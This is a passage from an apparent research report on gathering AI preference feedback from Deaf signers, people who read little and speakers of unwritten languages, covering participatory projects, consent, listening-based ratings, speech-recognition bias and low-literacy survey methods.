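The Samiksha researchers spoke to the organisations and the workers separately. Kamikubo, Glasser and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Collaboration to Center the Deaf Community in Sign Language AI*, brought practitioners and signers into the same conversation. They first surveyed 35 machine-learning practitioners, 19 of whom had worked on sign language, and 10 Deaf or hard-of-hearing signers in the United States.

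Nine of the 10 signers wanted work on real-time translation from sign language into speech or text. Practitioners most often chose sign language understanding, including grammar and vocabulary, which 57% of them selected but only one signer did. About half the practitioners also chose translation from sign language, so the two groups' interests overlapped. About a quarter of practitioners believed that ASL is a universal language. Those with sign language experience did not score significantly better on questions about Deaf people and culture, although a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected in groups this small.

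The team then held eight two-hour video sessions, each pairing a Deaf ASL expert with a machine-learning expert. Each pair imagined starting a sign language project and wrote down questions to discuss with a collaborator. The 16 participants produced 150 questions. The ASL experts more often asked why the project should exist, who would pay for the technology and who would regulate it. The machine-learning experts focused on tasks, deliverables and places to test. Four of the eight ASL experts and one of the eight machine-learning experts raised questions about benefits and ethics. However, mostly machine-learning experts asked whether the project needed AI at all.

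The participants wrote their questions in English, with interpreters on the call, and some meaning was lost. One signer wanted to ask whether a project should focus on the people, on how the technology works or on how to present it to the community, but the written note read "Is it the people, function, or exposure?" The researchers could recover the original question because they had kept the video. Someone who stores only an English summary of a signed explanation could not detect such a loss.

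All 10 surveyed signers had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with about 23% of Deaf adults in the United States. The sessions also had interpreters, Deaf and hearing facilitators and a $50 payment, and Kamikubo and colleagues acknowledge that most real collaborations have worse conditions. Because the projects were imaginary, the sessions can supply good questions for a first meeting but cannot show that asking those questions improves a system.

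### The European Union of the Deaf's seven lessons

EUD has experience of projects that had to deliver something. From 2021 to 2023 it was a partner in SignON and in EASIER, a similar translation project, which together received €9.6 million from the European Union. Each had more than 60 members, most of them hearing, and EUD led the work with users in both. De Meulder and colleagues, two of whom worked on the projects for EUD, drew seven lessons:

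1. Count deaf partners' extra work as work. Deaf staff booked interpreters, coached hearing colleagues on reaching deaf audiences and found participants through their own friends and contacts. The time came out of their main duties.
2. Manage expectations. Applicants have to promise a lot to win grants. Asking users to rate a poor system is still worthwhile, because low scores show funders how far the technology has to go.
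3. "Crip" the process, which means building it around disabled people's needs from the start. A meeting called for the next day shuts out anyone who has to book an interpreter.
4. Find other methods to reduce fatigue. The two projects asked several deaf communities for much the same feedback at the same time. SignON also tried a Shakespeare performance in Irish Sign Language, followed by a discussion of AI.
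5. Consider who is giving the feedback. EUD, a mostly white organisation, asked an outside group to lead a session with deaf people from ethnic minorities. Some deafblind and older participants preferred individual interviews.
6. Make sure that participation is more than a display of virtue. Hearing researchers can advance their careers through a project's inclusive image while deaf partners stay in the same roles.
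7. Foster deaf leadership. Neither project had a deaf principal investigator.

Pay was uneven. EASIER paid the people who evaluated its technology, but its first focus groups relied on volunteers. SignON did not pay audiences at its public events, and the deaf experts on both advisory boards were unpaid.

The account is based on informal observations, and the hearing partners might describe parts of it differently. Still, facts such as who led each project and who was paid do not depend much on who describes them.

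### Participation and power

Participation has practical value because communities know things developers do not and can reach people developers cannot. In one round of EASIER's evaluations, the only group known to include non-binary participants was the one with a non-binary facilitator. Communities can also spot a bad standard. *Cripping AI* (2026) notes that some long-standing sign language benchmarks consist of signing by interpreters. A system could do well on them and still cope badly with the way deaf people sign to one another.

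Critics reply that participation often hides who holds power. A deaf organisation's name on a proposal reassures funders and the public, while hearing researchers keep control of the budget and the agenda. *Systemic Biases in Sign Language AI Research* (2024), a Deaf-led critique, adds that including Deaf people in each project does not solve the structural problem. There are far more projects than Deaf researchers to join them, and a Deaf researcher who declines one may feel that refusing harms the community.

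EUD joined projects because it expected them to go ahead with or without it, and joining gave it some influence. It turned down proposals that looked tokenistic or whose partners would not accept feedback. Kamikubo and colleagues argue for learning in both directions, with practitioners studying Deaf culture and signers studying machine learning, instead of passing all the responsibility to Deaf researchers. De Meulder and colleagues want hearing researchers to move into supporting roles, and they want projects to train more deaf researchers.

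These replies work on different timescales. Training a generation of deaf researchers takes years, while a collector may have to finish a dataset by spring. The criticism applies most strongly to projects that claim to share power but do not. A collector can avoid that charge by stating in writing which decisions the community controls and which the company keeps. For example, the community could have a veto over publishing recordings.

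### What participation has changed

People can enjoy a workshop that changes nothing, so their satisfaction is weak evidence that they influenced the project. A record of the plan before and after they took part is better evidence. Samiksha provides such a record, in which workers struggled to judge accuracy and the next version asked about trust. SignON first planned for uses that included workplace conversations and urgent news broadcasts. After users rejected some of these uses, the team narrowed the plan to low-risk situations, with hospitality as the main demonstration. User feedback was only part of the reason, because the team also wanted a coherent demonstration.

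In EASIER, feedback helped the team refine the signing avatar's mouth movements and the steps for using the app. EASIER had scheduled two rounds of evaluation during development, while SignON had no such checkpoints. This is a comparison of only two projects, but it suggests that feedback is more likely to change details when a project schedules a time to show people unfinished work.

None of these projects built a second version without the community, so they cannot show that participation improved the result. The 2023 consultation by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project came closer because it led to a comparison with a model trained on Anthropic's own principles. A similar test for signers would be fairly simple. A group of signers and a group of developers would each write criteria, raters would score the same outputs under both sets, and a new group of signers would say which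 outputs they preferred.

### Consent without reading

SignON gave people at its events consent forms in the written and signed languages of their country. For speakers of an unwritten language, or people who read little, the equivalent is a recorded explanation in their own language, played in short parts with time for questions. To check that the participant has understood, the collector should ask them to explain in their own words what will happen to the recording of them, and then correct any mistakes. The participant can then say or sign yes or no to each use. It helps to have someone present who speaks the language and does not work for the project, because people may find it hard to refuse an organisation that also runs their clinic.

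Unlike a ticked box, a recording of someone's voice or signing can identify them. Boston University's Deaf Center explains that video of signing is deeply personal and can't be anonymised the way text can. Even in a transcript, removing names may not be enough. De Meulder and colleagues describe a deaf participant who could be identified just from having moved to a country with very few deaf foreigners. EASIER kept its focus-group report confidential for a similar reason.

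Since training needs only the choice, a collector can offer to keep the choice and delete the recording once someone has checked it. The collector needs to get separate consent for each of three other uses of the explanation, which are letting researchers study it, training a speech or sign language system on it, and publishing it.

*The FATE Landscape of Sign Language AI Datasets*, by Bragg, Caselli and colleagues, examines the fairness and ethics of such collections but leaves large questions open, including who owns the recordings. Storing files in the contributors' own region, which Karya's platform now allows, does not settle who may sell or license them. A community organisation could hold the recordings and license them for named uses and a fixed period, while each person keeps the right to withdraw. Before they agree, contributors need to be told that deleting a recording does not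 remove its influence from a model that has already trained on it.

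## Collecting preferences by listening and speaking

Once a community and a collector have agreed on a task, the most direct way to remove reading and writing from it is to play the answers aloud and let people reply by voice. Researchers have compared reading with listening on real chatbot answers, but most of what they know about spoken replies comes from surveys on other subjects.

### Running a comparison by ear

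Suppose the health-advice service in central India wants Hindi speakers to compare two spoken answers about a child's fever. The rater hears the user's question and any earlier conversation it depends on, then the first answer in full, then the second. The software should prevent skipping on this first pass, because someone who has heard ten seconds of an answer cannot judge the rest. After that, the rater can replay either answer. In the reading and listening experiment by Broukhim and colleagues, listeners went back to the first answer after hearing the second in 23% of comparisons.

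Raters have to listen to two answers one after the other, and they tend to favour the one they hear last. In the experiment, this recency effect was about 2.6 points on a 100-point scale. The usual remedy is to play answer A first for half the raters and answer B first for the other half.

Varying which answer raters hear first corrects for order effects better with ratings than with choices. Suppose raters would give A 70 points and B 69 if order made no difference, and that whichever answer comes second gains 2.6. Raters who hear A first will score B higher, at 71.6 to 70, and those who hear B first will score A higher, at 72.6 to 69. Averaged over two equal groups, A keeps its one-point lead. If the same people gave only a choice, half would pick A and half B, and the lead would disappear. Broukhim and colleagues therefore recommend a continuous rating for audio. They also asked for a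 choice, with a tie allowed, after the ratings. Collecting both is sensible where raters are comfortable with a slider, but a choice is much easier to explain to those who are not.

The task also needs an attention check that people can complete by listening. The researchers began each session with a sensible answer and a nonsensical one, and excluded anyone who preferred the nonsensical one. This removed 13% of listeners and 9% of readers, a difference that could be due to chance. In a noisy home, a person could fail because of a poor loudspeaker, so the sound is worth testing first.

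### The same words, read and heard

Broukhim and colleagues took 100 prompts from PRISM, each with two chatbot answers. They chose a quarter of the prompts because the two answers differed greatly in length. A speech program read the answers in a neutral female voice, and the researchers checked the clips for mispronunciations. They recruited 106 people in the United States through Prolific and assigned half to reading and half to listening. After the attention check, 94 remained, and about nine people in each group rated each answer. Readers saw the answers one after the other, just as listeners heard them, to keep the two tasks as similar as possible.

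| | Listening | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of one rater | 0.312 | 0.241 |
| Reliability of the panel's average | 0.806 | 0.738 |
| Average rating gap when a rater declared a preference | 27.9 points | 41.7 points |
| Average time per comparison | 136 seconds | 79 seconds |
| Average session | 47 minutes | 27 minutes |

Reliability here is an intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from the answers rather than from differences between raters or noise. For a single listener, that share was 31%. Averaging several people's scores cancels much of the noise, so the panel's figure is far higher. Three or four raters gave moderate reliability and about nine gave good reliability for audio. The differences between listening and reading could be due to chance, so the safe conclusion is that listeners were about as consistent as readers.

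However, listeners and readers gave the higher average score to the same answer on only 53 of the 100 prompts, about what chance would give. Much of this disagreement is probably noise rather than an effect of hearing the answers. On a subset of 30 prompts, the researchers split the raters within each group into random halves, and the halves agreed on the winner only about 55% of the time. Half a panel is noisier than a full one, but this still shows that the winners were unstable. A panel can have high reliability even when its winners are unstable, because raters can agree that the answers to one prompt are good and those to another are poor while disagreeing about which of two similar answers is better.

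There is stronger evidence that listening affected how strong the preferences were. Listening did not shift ratings in one direction overall, but a statistical model that let its effect vary by prompt fitted the data significantly better than one that did not. Listeners had stronger preferences than readers on some prompts and weaker ones on others.

The largest disagreements suggest why. When one user asked for an interesting fact about fish, readers preferred an answer with three facts, by 82 points to 48, while listeners preferred an answer with one, by 91 to 58. Another answer recommended a film and then ended with invented dialogue. Readers scored it about the same as the alternative, since they could skip the extra text. Listeners had to hear it all and gave it 34 points, compared with 75 for the alternative. These are the most extreme of 100 cases, so they illustrate possible causes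 but don't show how common each one is.

Listeners and readers both scored longer answers higher, but the effect was about 40% larger for readers. In the reasons they typed, listeners more often used the words "user" and "help", while readers more often mentioned "detail". Listening may lead people to think more about whether an answer serves the person who asked.

When listeners declared a preference, their two scores differed by a median of 20 points, compared with 34 for readers. Anyone who turns scores into training pairs therefore has to set the cut-off for a tie separately for each modality. If they treated every gap under 25 points as a tie, as they might for text, they would discard more than half of the preferences that listeners declared.

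Every rater in the study was an adult who spoke English, and 88% were native speakers. About half had a bachelor's degree. In the main study, listeners also had to read the conversation history, which may have affected the results. 40 of the prompts made sense only in light of the previous turn, and listeners and readers picked different winners on 68% of those prompts, compared with 35% of the prompts that stood alone. The study is good evidence that fluent readers judge some answers differently when they hear them instead of reading them, but people who cannot read might respond differently.

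### Voices and synthetic ratings

Broukhim and colleagues then tested whether their results depended on the voice. Another 48 people heard 30 of the prompts in one of three new voices. With two of them, the rating gaps stayed narrow. With the most expressive voice, the average gap was 37 points, compared with 29 for the original voice and 41 for text on the same prompts. That voice was also faster and came from different software, so expressiveness is the most likely explanation, but not the only possible one.

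In another test, raters also heard the conversation history. When one voice read both the user's and the chatbot's turns, 10 of the 22 raters barely moved the slider, and agreement between raters fell almost to zero. When each speaker had a different voice, only 2 of 23 barely moved it. It is unclear whether the single voice bored raters or that group happened to be inattentive, but using two voices takes almost no extra work and makes a conversation easier to follow. The two answers being compared should be in the same voice, since people who liked the sound of a clip also gave higher scores to its content.

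Finally, the researchers asked three AI models to score the same answers as text and as audio, producing synthetic ratings, which are a model's judgments used in place of a person's. GPT-4o's scores differed from the human average by about 12 points for audio and 14 for text, and the other two models' scores were also closer to human scores for audio. Broukhim and colleagues call synthetic ratings viable proxies for human ones. That seems too generous if the ratings are used to decide individual comparisons, because an error of 12 points on each answer could easily reverse a preference when the typical gap is 20.

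The model's ratings look more useful for deciding how many people to ask. A single listener agreed with the full panel's winner 76% of the time when the model scored two audio answers very differently, and 52% of the time when it scored them almost the same. The researchers suggest using two human raters instead of three when GPT-4o's scores for two audio answers differ by more than 9 points, which saves a third of the ratings on those prompts. Anyone collecting preferences from Hindi speakers in villages would need to test this again, since the experiment doesn't show that a model can predict where those speakers will agree.

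### Answers written for the ear

The models in that experiment wrote all their answers to be read on a screen. In *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models* (2024), Cho, Jedema and colleagues had already found that such answers suit listeners poorly. They had GPT-4 answer 80 requests and asked people to rate the answers both as text and as speech. Scores for relevance, helpfulness and correctness hardly changed. On a scale from 0 to 2, the score for length fell from 1.70 in text to 1.44 in speech, while scores for the amount of information and ease of understanding fell by less. When people marked an answer down for length, it was too long 90% of the time.

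This fits the later finding that listeners still gave somewhat higher scores to longer answers. PRISM's answers were already short, about half the 182 words that unprompted GPT-4 averaged in the 2024 study. Listeners may well want more than one sentence but less than a page.

Cho and colleagues then collected about 20,000 comparisons from 71 people in English-speaking countries. Raters could only listen, and had to hear the request and both answers in full, in random order, before saying which answer was better and by how much. They then gave a brief explanation. The researchers used the choices to train two small open models, with both a reward model and direct preference optimization, which shows that the method works all the way from collecting preferences to training.

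Much of the improvement needed no training. The researchers wrote instructions based on advice for radio journalists, such as using simple sentences, avoiding lists, and giving only the first few steps of a long procedure before asking whether to continue. With these instructions, GPT-4's answers shrank to 37 words, and listeners preferred them or called a tie in 88% of comparisons. For the two small models, combining instructions and examples with preference training worked best. The resulting answers beat or tied the original models' answers about three quarters of the time. One of the small models gave slightly longer answers after training, so listeners wanted more than brevity.

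People collecting preferences should rewrite answers for speech before asking raters to compare them. Otherwise, raters will often choose whichever recording is less tiresome to hear, and the collectors will learn little about what advice the raters want.

To become raters, candidates had to judge ten practice pairs and agree closely with the researchers' own judgments. Those who fell short got feedback and tried again. This test is reasonable if raters are applying a standard that the researchers have already set, but if the purpose is to learn what a new group prefers, it will exclude people whose preferences differ from the researchers'.

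### Training on conversations without asking the users

Some developers collect speech without asking anyone to compare outputs. Wu, Mazaré and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions*, worked with Moshi, an open-source chatbot that listens and talks at the same time, so that it can interrupt people or be interrupted. They let a large number of users talk to it about whatever they liked, and turned the conversations into training pairs:

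1. Speech recognition software transcribed the user's words and recorded when each was spoken. The team then deleted the user's audio for privacy.
2. Another AI model, Mistral Large 2, read the transcript and scored Moshi's replies for qualities such as helpfulness, safety and accuracy. It also looked for interruptions and for silences where Moshi should have answered, and a separate program checked the timing.
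3. For each faulty reply, the same model wrote a better one, or the team moved the original reply to a better moment.
4. A speech program read out the new reply and recreated the user's side of the conversation in an artificial voice, with the original pauses.

Each pair had the repaired reply as the preferred item and the faulty one as the rejected item. The largest set without overlapping conversations contained 154,301 pairs, 57% of which concerned only timing. The final training mix had 93,490 pairs. After training, Moshi's average score rose from 36.1% to 39.2% on three tests of spoken question answering, and from 70.9% to 77.8% on two safety tests.

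The training data came from users' conversations, but Mistral Large 2 supplied the preferences. No user said which reply was better or heard the repaired one. A sigh or an irritated tone would have been a clue to what the user thought, but these cues were lost when the audio was deleted. Wu and colleagues found that training worked best when they used only the words of the replies, not their sound, so the feedback did little to teach Moshi how to speak.

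To evaluate the result, one group of people talked to the old and new versions, and a second group rated transcripts of 99 conversations with each. The new version did better on coherence, engagement and relevance in conversations of about 30 seconds. In longer ones it was more engaging, but the results for coherence and relevance were mixed. The researchers suggest that future work should also collect ratings from the people who hold the conversations. Those ratings would be more important than the second group's to someone collecting preferences.

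A later paper on the same problem, *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026), also used software to decide which reply was better. It built 165,700 pairs from a well-known collection of recorded telephone calls and added pairs about sound and emotion.

### A choice or a spoken comment

A user who could not type might still have told Moshi what was wrong with a reply. Open-ended spoken comments have advantages over choices between two answers. The speaker needs to hear only one answer, can comment during ordinary use, and can point out a fault that a choice would not reveal because both answers share it. For example, someone might say that the advice about a child's fever assumes there is a pharmacy nearby.

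Preference training requires a label showing which of two outputs is better, so someone has to interpret the comment to produce one. The collector could write a new answer that mentions what to do without a pharmacy and label it as preferred, much as Mistral Large 2 did for Moshi. That label would be a guess about what the speaker wanted, but the collector could easily check it by playing both versions to the speaker, or to other people from the same group, and asking which is better.

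Comments also come mostly from people who have a complaint or enjoy talking, whereas a collector can ask everyone in a sample to choose between answers. Choices and comments work well together if the rater first presses a button for the better answer and then explains why in a few words. If the explanation is unclear or the recording fails, the choice is still usable.

### Whether people will speak their answers

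*Towards Crowd-Based Requirements Engineering for Digital Farming (CrowdRE4DF)* (Groen, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) presents Farmers' Voice, a prototype phone app that records spoken feedback and transcribes it. The app is for farmers who can write but rarely have the chance because they spend little time at a desk. Before building it, the team had found only 6,280 public reviews across 24 farming apps, and 41% of the reviews they sampled had no relevant content.

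Five German farmers tried giving feedback by voice in an office and on a stationary tractor with its engine at full power. All five said they preferred it to typing, including one who had never used a voice assistant. They worried about heavy dialects, technical abbreviations and privacy. Farmers might fear, for instance, that a comment about fertiliser would reach the authorities and lead to new restrictions.

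Transcription errors amounted to 30% of the words in the office and 36% on the tractor, although the team describes the transcription as accurate. The researchers measured this by having the farmers read a prepared text aloud, a test that someone with low literacy could not take. The farmers gave feedback on farming technology and never compared AI outputs. The trial shows that the idea is workable, but with five volunteers it gives little evidence of how many farmers would use it.

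Larger surveys have had less success with voice answers. *Expanding Survey Response Options* (Revilla and Couper, 2026) reviews experiments in which people answered open questions by voice or by typing. In one German study, 45% of those asked to record their answers abandoned the survey, compared with 13% of those who typed. In a Spanish study, 63% of Android users asked to record their voice answered none of six questions, compared with 2% of those who typed. When a Dutch survey offered a choice, 94% chose to type. Some people had technical problems, some were somewhere they couldn't talk, and others preferred writing.

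In an experiment, Revilla and Couper asked 1,001 members of a Spanish online panel two questions about nursing homes. One group could only type. The others could dictate, record their voice or type, and in two of those groups the typing box appeared only if someone tried to skip the question. Fewer people answered when they could use voice, especially when recording came first. But the group that could only type had the lowest share of valid answers, and the groups steered towards voice generally gave longer answers and covered more themes.

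None of these surveys concerned AI outputs, and nearly all the respondents had joined online panels where they were used to typing. People who cannot type often have no way to answer except by speaking, so the high refusal rates may not apply to them. A German election study hints at this. It reported that voice recording encouraged older and less educated people to answer, although typing brought in more than twice as many comments overall. Some people will probably still refuse to be recorded, so a collector should offer them another way to answer, such as a button or a conversation with a person.

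### What a transcript loses

Recordings are slow to listen to, so most projects turn them into text. The standard measure of how well this works is the word error rate. It adds up the words that the software replaced, left out or inserted, and divides by the number of words the person said:

Word error rate = (replaced + left out + inserted) / words spoken

Word error rate counts every word equally. Suppose a rater says, "I did not like the second one, it was rude." Leaving out "not" would reverse the preference and replacing "the" with "a" would not, but each is one error in ten words, so the error rate is 10% either way. A low error rate is therefore reassuring only if someone has checked the words that express the judgment.

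Speech recognition systems also make many more errors for some speakers than for others. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of English recordings. In each set, they compared a standard accent with the accent the systems handled worst. The average gap in error rate ranged from 9 percentage points (Irish versus standard southern British English) to 26 points (Vietnamese-accented versus mainstream American English). The gap clearly narrowed over time in only two sets. Newer systems sometimes did far worse on an accent than older ones, so a collector should test again after every software update.

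Error rates also differ among native speakers in one region. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) tested products from Apple, Amazon, Google and IBM on recordings from the US Pacific Northwest. The average error rate was 15% for white speakers, 20% for Black speakers, 21% for members of the Yakama Nation and 23% for Mexican American speakers. Amazon's error rate was no higher than 13% for any group, while IBM's reached 35%.

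Speech systems are accurate enough to use on some recordings of children but not on others. In *ChildVox* (2026), a set of tests on children's sounds and speech, the best system had an error rate of 14.8% on one collection of recordings and 40.2% on another, made during autism assessments. *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025) reports error rates of 18% for children aged three to five and 12% for adults, but only four children wore the microphones. It also warns that Whisper, a widely used system from OpenAI, can invent speech when nobody is talking. If this happens while a shy child is silent, the invented words could be recorded as the child's opinion.

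The accuracy of speech recognition also varies greatly by language. On the recordings of Arabic-speaking children in *Arabic Little STT* (2025), the best version of Whisper had a word error rate of 66%. A faster version reached 125%, which is possible because inserted words count as errors.

Poor speech recognition can remove people from a dataset as well as garble what they said. Wu and colleagues dropped conversations with repeated transcription mistakes before training Moshi. This is sensible, but if the software fails more often on certain accents, the filter will also drop more conversations from people with those accents. The audit of who is missing should include this step.

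Even a perfect transcript leaves out tone, emphasis and hesitation, which can show whether "that's fine" means approval or resignation. *The Sound of Respondents*, a study of a German smartphone survey, used the pitch and loudness of recorded answers to estimate how interested people were. But software does not yet interpret such cues reliably. The farmers in Germany found that the emotion detector in their app recognised anger but labelled most other feedback as neutral or sad.

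For some groups, there is no published error rate for speech recognition software. Before *A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) collected recordings from 57 speakers, the Nepali-accented speakers in a leading test of Indian accents all came from India. A collector can get a useful estimate by having a fluent speaker of the same variety transcribe a hundred comments and comparing those transcripts with the software's. If the software often gets the commenter's judgment wrong, the transcriber should listen to the remaining comments before anyone deletes the audio. It is safer to collect the choices themselves as button presses, which need no transcription.

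## Working with people who read little or whose language is not written

Playing answers aloud and recording replies takes the text out of a rating task, but the task can still depend on things people learn at school, such as how to use five-point scales, multiple-choice questions and words like "completeness". For people with little schooling, the collector also has to change the form of the response. Speakers of unwritten languages may have plenty of schooling in another language, but a collector who records comments in the unwritten one has to find a way to store and check them without a script.

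### Why reading the task aloud is not enough

A field worker reading at 150 words a minute would need nearly seven minutes to read out one of the thousand-word comparisons from NVIDIA's dataset, not counting the guidelines. A listener who forgot, for example, which answer mentioned a clinic would have to ask the field worker to repeat the answers, which many people would find embarrassing.

A numbered scale also requires the listener to remember a code. Patnaik, Brunskill and Thies (2009), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Data Collection on Mobile Phones*, trained 13 health and hospital workers in Gujarat, western India, to report on pretend tuberculosis patients. For one method, the workers had a printed card with instructions to enter 1 for no cough, 2 for a rare cough, and so on up to 5. Some entered 0 for no cough, which is arguably the more natural number. These workers all had at least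 ten years of schooling. Someone who has never filled in a form could easily think that 1 on a five-point scale means first place.

Abstract criteria can also make it hard to give feedback. *Cultivating Spoken Language Technologies for Unwritten Languages* (Reitmaier, Raju and colleagues, 2024) draws on research into orality, the ways people organise knowledge in cultures that use little or no writing. Designers who follow this research avoid abstract categories and complicated hierarchies, and rely on repetition and stories. Critics object that the underlying theory treats oral cultures as inferior to literate ones. The practical advice is sensible even if the theory is wrong, since anyone may struggle to score "helpfulness" separately from "clarity" without practice. A question about a situation, such as "If your sister asked this, which answer should she hear?", is easier to answer.

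Spoken menus are hard to use because listeners can't look back at the options. In *A Comparative Study of Speech and Dialed Input Voice Interfaces*, Patel, Agarwal and colleagues (2009) tested a phone service that gave farmers in Gujarat agricultural information. The hardest step was sorting a question into a category, because farmers had to go through several menus and choose one of nine crops and one of six topics. Raters who are asked to pick a reason from a list of eight face a similar task.

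### Two buttons, a keypad or a person

The simplest answer format is a choice between two options. Preference training needs only the choice, so this format loses less information than it seems to. If 14 of 20 raters choose answer A, the share is 70%, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns this into a score difference of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The strength of the group's preference comes from how many people chose each answer, so nobody has to rate how strongly they feel. With only 20 raters the estimate is rough, since the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 90%. Two buttons also don't record whether those 14 people strongly prefer A or barely care, so raters need a way to say that they can't choose.

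Raters can choose by pressing a key or by speaking. Patel and colleagues assigned each of 45 farmers to one of these methods. Most of the farmers had less than an eighth-grade education, and 87% had never used a computer. Those who pressed keys completed 74% of their tasks, compared with 61% for those who spoke single-word commands. The advantage was clearest among farmers under 30 and those with less schooling. Several farmers who could not read understood how to use the keypad.

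Farmers found it unnatural to speak in single words, and they had trouble recovering when the software misrecognised their words. Speakers completed 67% of tasks when the software made no mistakes and 42% when it made at least one. Software now handles whole sentences in major languages, so the keypad's advantage there is probably smaller than it was in 2009. The keypad should still be the better choice for languages that no software recognises reliably.

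The study also found smaller problems that a collector can easily avoid. The instructions didn't explain the beep that signaled when to answer, and many farmers answered too early or not at all. Some also had trouble switching between pressing keys and speaking, which a rater would have to do if asked to press a button and then give a reason. In home tests, the researchers gave keypad users a headset because people can't see the keys while holding a phone to their ear.

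A person can also take down the answers. Patnaik and colleagues compared electronic forms on a phone, coded text messages and calls to a live operator, who asked each question, repeated the answer back and typed it in. Workers made errors in 4.2% of entries with forms and 4.5% with text messages, while the error rate for calls was 0.45%. Each report had 11 entries, so 38% of the reports sent by form or text contained a mistake, compared with one of the 20 sent by voice, in which the operator had mistyped an answer.

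Calls took longer, at 2 minutes 20 seconds compared with about 1 minute 40 seconds, and only one of the 13 workers liked them best, largely because the connections were poor. The researchers estimated that, for the tuberculosis programme they were planning, an operator would cost $4.59 per patient, compared with $2.99 for text messages and $7.89 for forms.

These workers were reporting facts, such as a patient's temperature. An operator could probably record raters' choices just as accurately, but might also influence them, since people sometimes give the answer they think the asker wants. To reduce this risk, the operator could explain the task and then play recordings of the two answers without knowing which model produced which.

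Replacing the operator with an automated call is cheaper but loses many people. *Easy, Informative, and Cheap?* compared automated calls with human interviewers in a survey of 12,017 people in rural Pakistan who had received help from charities. The pickup rate was 57% lower with automated calls, and the rates of consent and completion were more than 90% lower. People said they distrusted automated calls, were busy or didn't want to use up their phone credit. A recorded female voice partly made up for the low rate of consent.

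Artha Global's *CRI Methodology Note* (2023) recommends automated calls for simple questions with a few possible answers, and warns that people abandon long surveys when nobody is there to encourage them. A single two-way comparison is simple enough for an automated call, but a session of 20 is probably too long. Automated calls may work better for a second session with people who already know the project.

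### Pictures and objects

On a tablet, a picture can stand for each answer. A pot might light up while the first answer plays and a tree during the second, and the rater then touches one. The pictures should have no obvious link to the topic and swap places between raters. A green tick and a red cross would be a poor choice, since they already mean right and wrong.

Pictures can also represent the options people choose between. In a choice experiment, researchers show people pairs of options that differ in a few features, and work out from many choices how much each feature matters. For people who read little, a card can show each feature as a drawing, such as a clock for waiting time and coins for cost. Someone collecting preferences could use such cards to find out whether people would rather get a quick answer from a chatbot or wait an hour for a nurse.

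Collectors can build consistency checks into the cards. One pair might include an option that is better in every respect, such as the same nurse with a shorter wait at a lower cost. They can also show another pair twice, swapping the sides the second time, to detect anyone who always touches the left-hand card. A person answering at random has a one in two chance of passing each check and a one in eight chance of passing three. Someone who fails may have been inattentive or may have understood the drawings differently.

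When Reitmaier and colleagues showed a villager a photo of a field newly planted with onions and asked for a spoken description, the villager talked about replanting the field. Such misunderstandings are common enough that anyone collecting feedback with pictures should first ask several people what each one shows. Some older villagers also couldn't see the printed photos in their dimly lit homes, so the researchers switched to a laptop screen.

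A drawing can't show that one chatbot answer is kinder or vaguer than another. Pictures are more useful for labeling the buttons, or for asking broad questions about how a service should work, than for representing the two answers being compared.

If the collector needs to know how strong a preference is, objects can replace a written scale. For example, a rater might divide ten beans between two bowls, one for each option. A split of nine to one shows a strong preference, and five to five is a tie. The rater can see the result and change it before the collector records it. The method needs a pilot, because some people may share the beans evenly out of politeness or treat the task as an arithmetic test.

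### Audio self-interviews

An operator or field worker usually learns what the rater chose, which may matter if the questions are about contraception or violence at home. In an audio self-interview, the rater instead listens to recorded questions through headphones and enters the answers on a device. Researchers have mostly used this method to ask about sexual behaviour, which people have strong reasons to hide from an interviewer.

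*A systematic review and meta-analysis of quantitative interviewing tools* (Phillips, Gomez and colleagues, 2010) combined 15 data sets from low- and middle-income countries, most of which compared audio self-interviews with face-to-face interviews. The more private methods raised the odds of reporting forced sex by 47%, but their effects on reports of condom use, number of partners and ever having had sex varied widely between studies. Private methods were more likely to increase reporting in Asia, in cities, and in groups where more than 60% had secondary education. This suggests that they may work less well for people with little schooling.

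In a 2015 trial in rural KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa, researchers sampled 504 adults and randomly assigned them to four survey methods: an interviewer with a paper form, an interviewer with a tablet, a tablet questionnaire that people read themselves, and the same questionnaire with audio. They interviewed 340 people. The typical interview took about 8 minutes with an interviewer using a tablet, 14 minutes when people read the questions themselves and 20 minutes with audio.

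People answering for themselves left 6.5% of the questions on sexual behaviour unanswered, compared with 4.4% of those answering an interviewer. But they admitted to more behaviour that others might disapprove of. On the seven most sensitive yes-or-no questions, an average of 6.1% answered yes, compared with 4.2% with an interviewer. The two groups did not clearly differ across all 15 yes-or-no questions, and nobody could check which answers were true.

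Some of the extra unanswered questions probably arose because the tablet displayed "Prefer not to answer", while interviewers did not offer that option aloud. A visible way to decline is useful for preference data even if it leaves more gaps, because a missing answer does less harm than a random one.

Audio helped people who couldn't read the screen. Of the 86 people assigned to the reading version, 24 switched to an interviewer, compared with 5 of the 80 assigned to audio. The most common reasons for switching were poor eyesight and being unable to read or write. In the local area, 78% of adults under 50 had attended secondary school, so the method might be harder to use where few people have.

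The tablets also had an unexpected benefit. The interviewers said people had suspected them of making up some of the more embarrassing questions and were reassured to see the questions on the screen. Recorded questions could similarly reassure people who can't read, since everyone hears the same words.

Most of the practical methods, including headphones, recorded instructions, practice questions and a way to decline, should carry over to rating AI outputs. No one has tested whether privacy changes which of two chatbot answers people choose. Privacy seems most likely to matter when the choice reveals something sensitive, such as when a woman prefers the answer that explains how to get contraception without telling her husband. For a question about crops, a helper in the room is probably more useful than privacy.

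### Three visits to a Banjara community

Recorded questions and buttons can also help speakers of unwritten languages, but a collector who also wants spoken comments needs a way to work with recordings of them. Reitmaier and colleagues worked on this over three visits to a Banjara farming community in Maharashtra, western India. India has about 30 million Banjaras. The community speaks Gormati, which has no script of its own, although some people can write it with the letters of a regional language.

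On the first visit, one researcher stayed with a family for five days, joined them in the fields and recorded photos, videos and sound. Almost the only writing in the settlement was on seed and pesticide packets. Most younger people could read Hindi and Marathi, but many older people could not, and some were not fluent in either language. Only a minority could write Gormati, using letters from other languages, and they rarely did. The team therefore decided to build a search tool that would find a photo from a spoken description, so that nobody would need to read or write Gormati.

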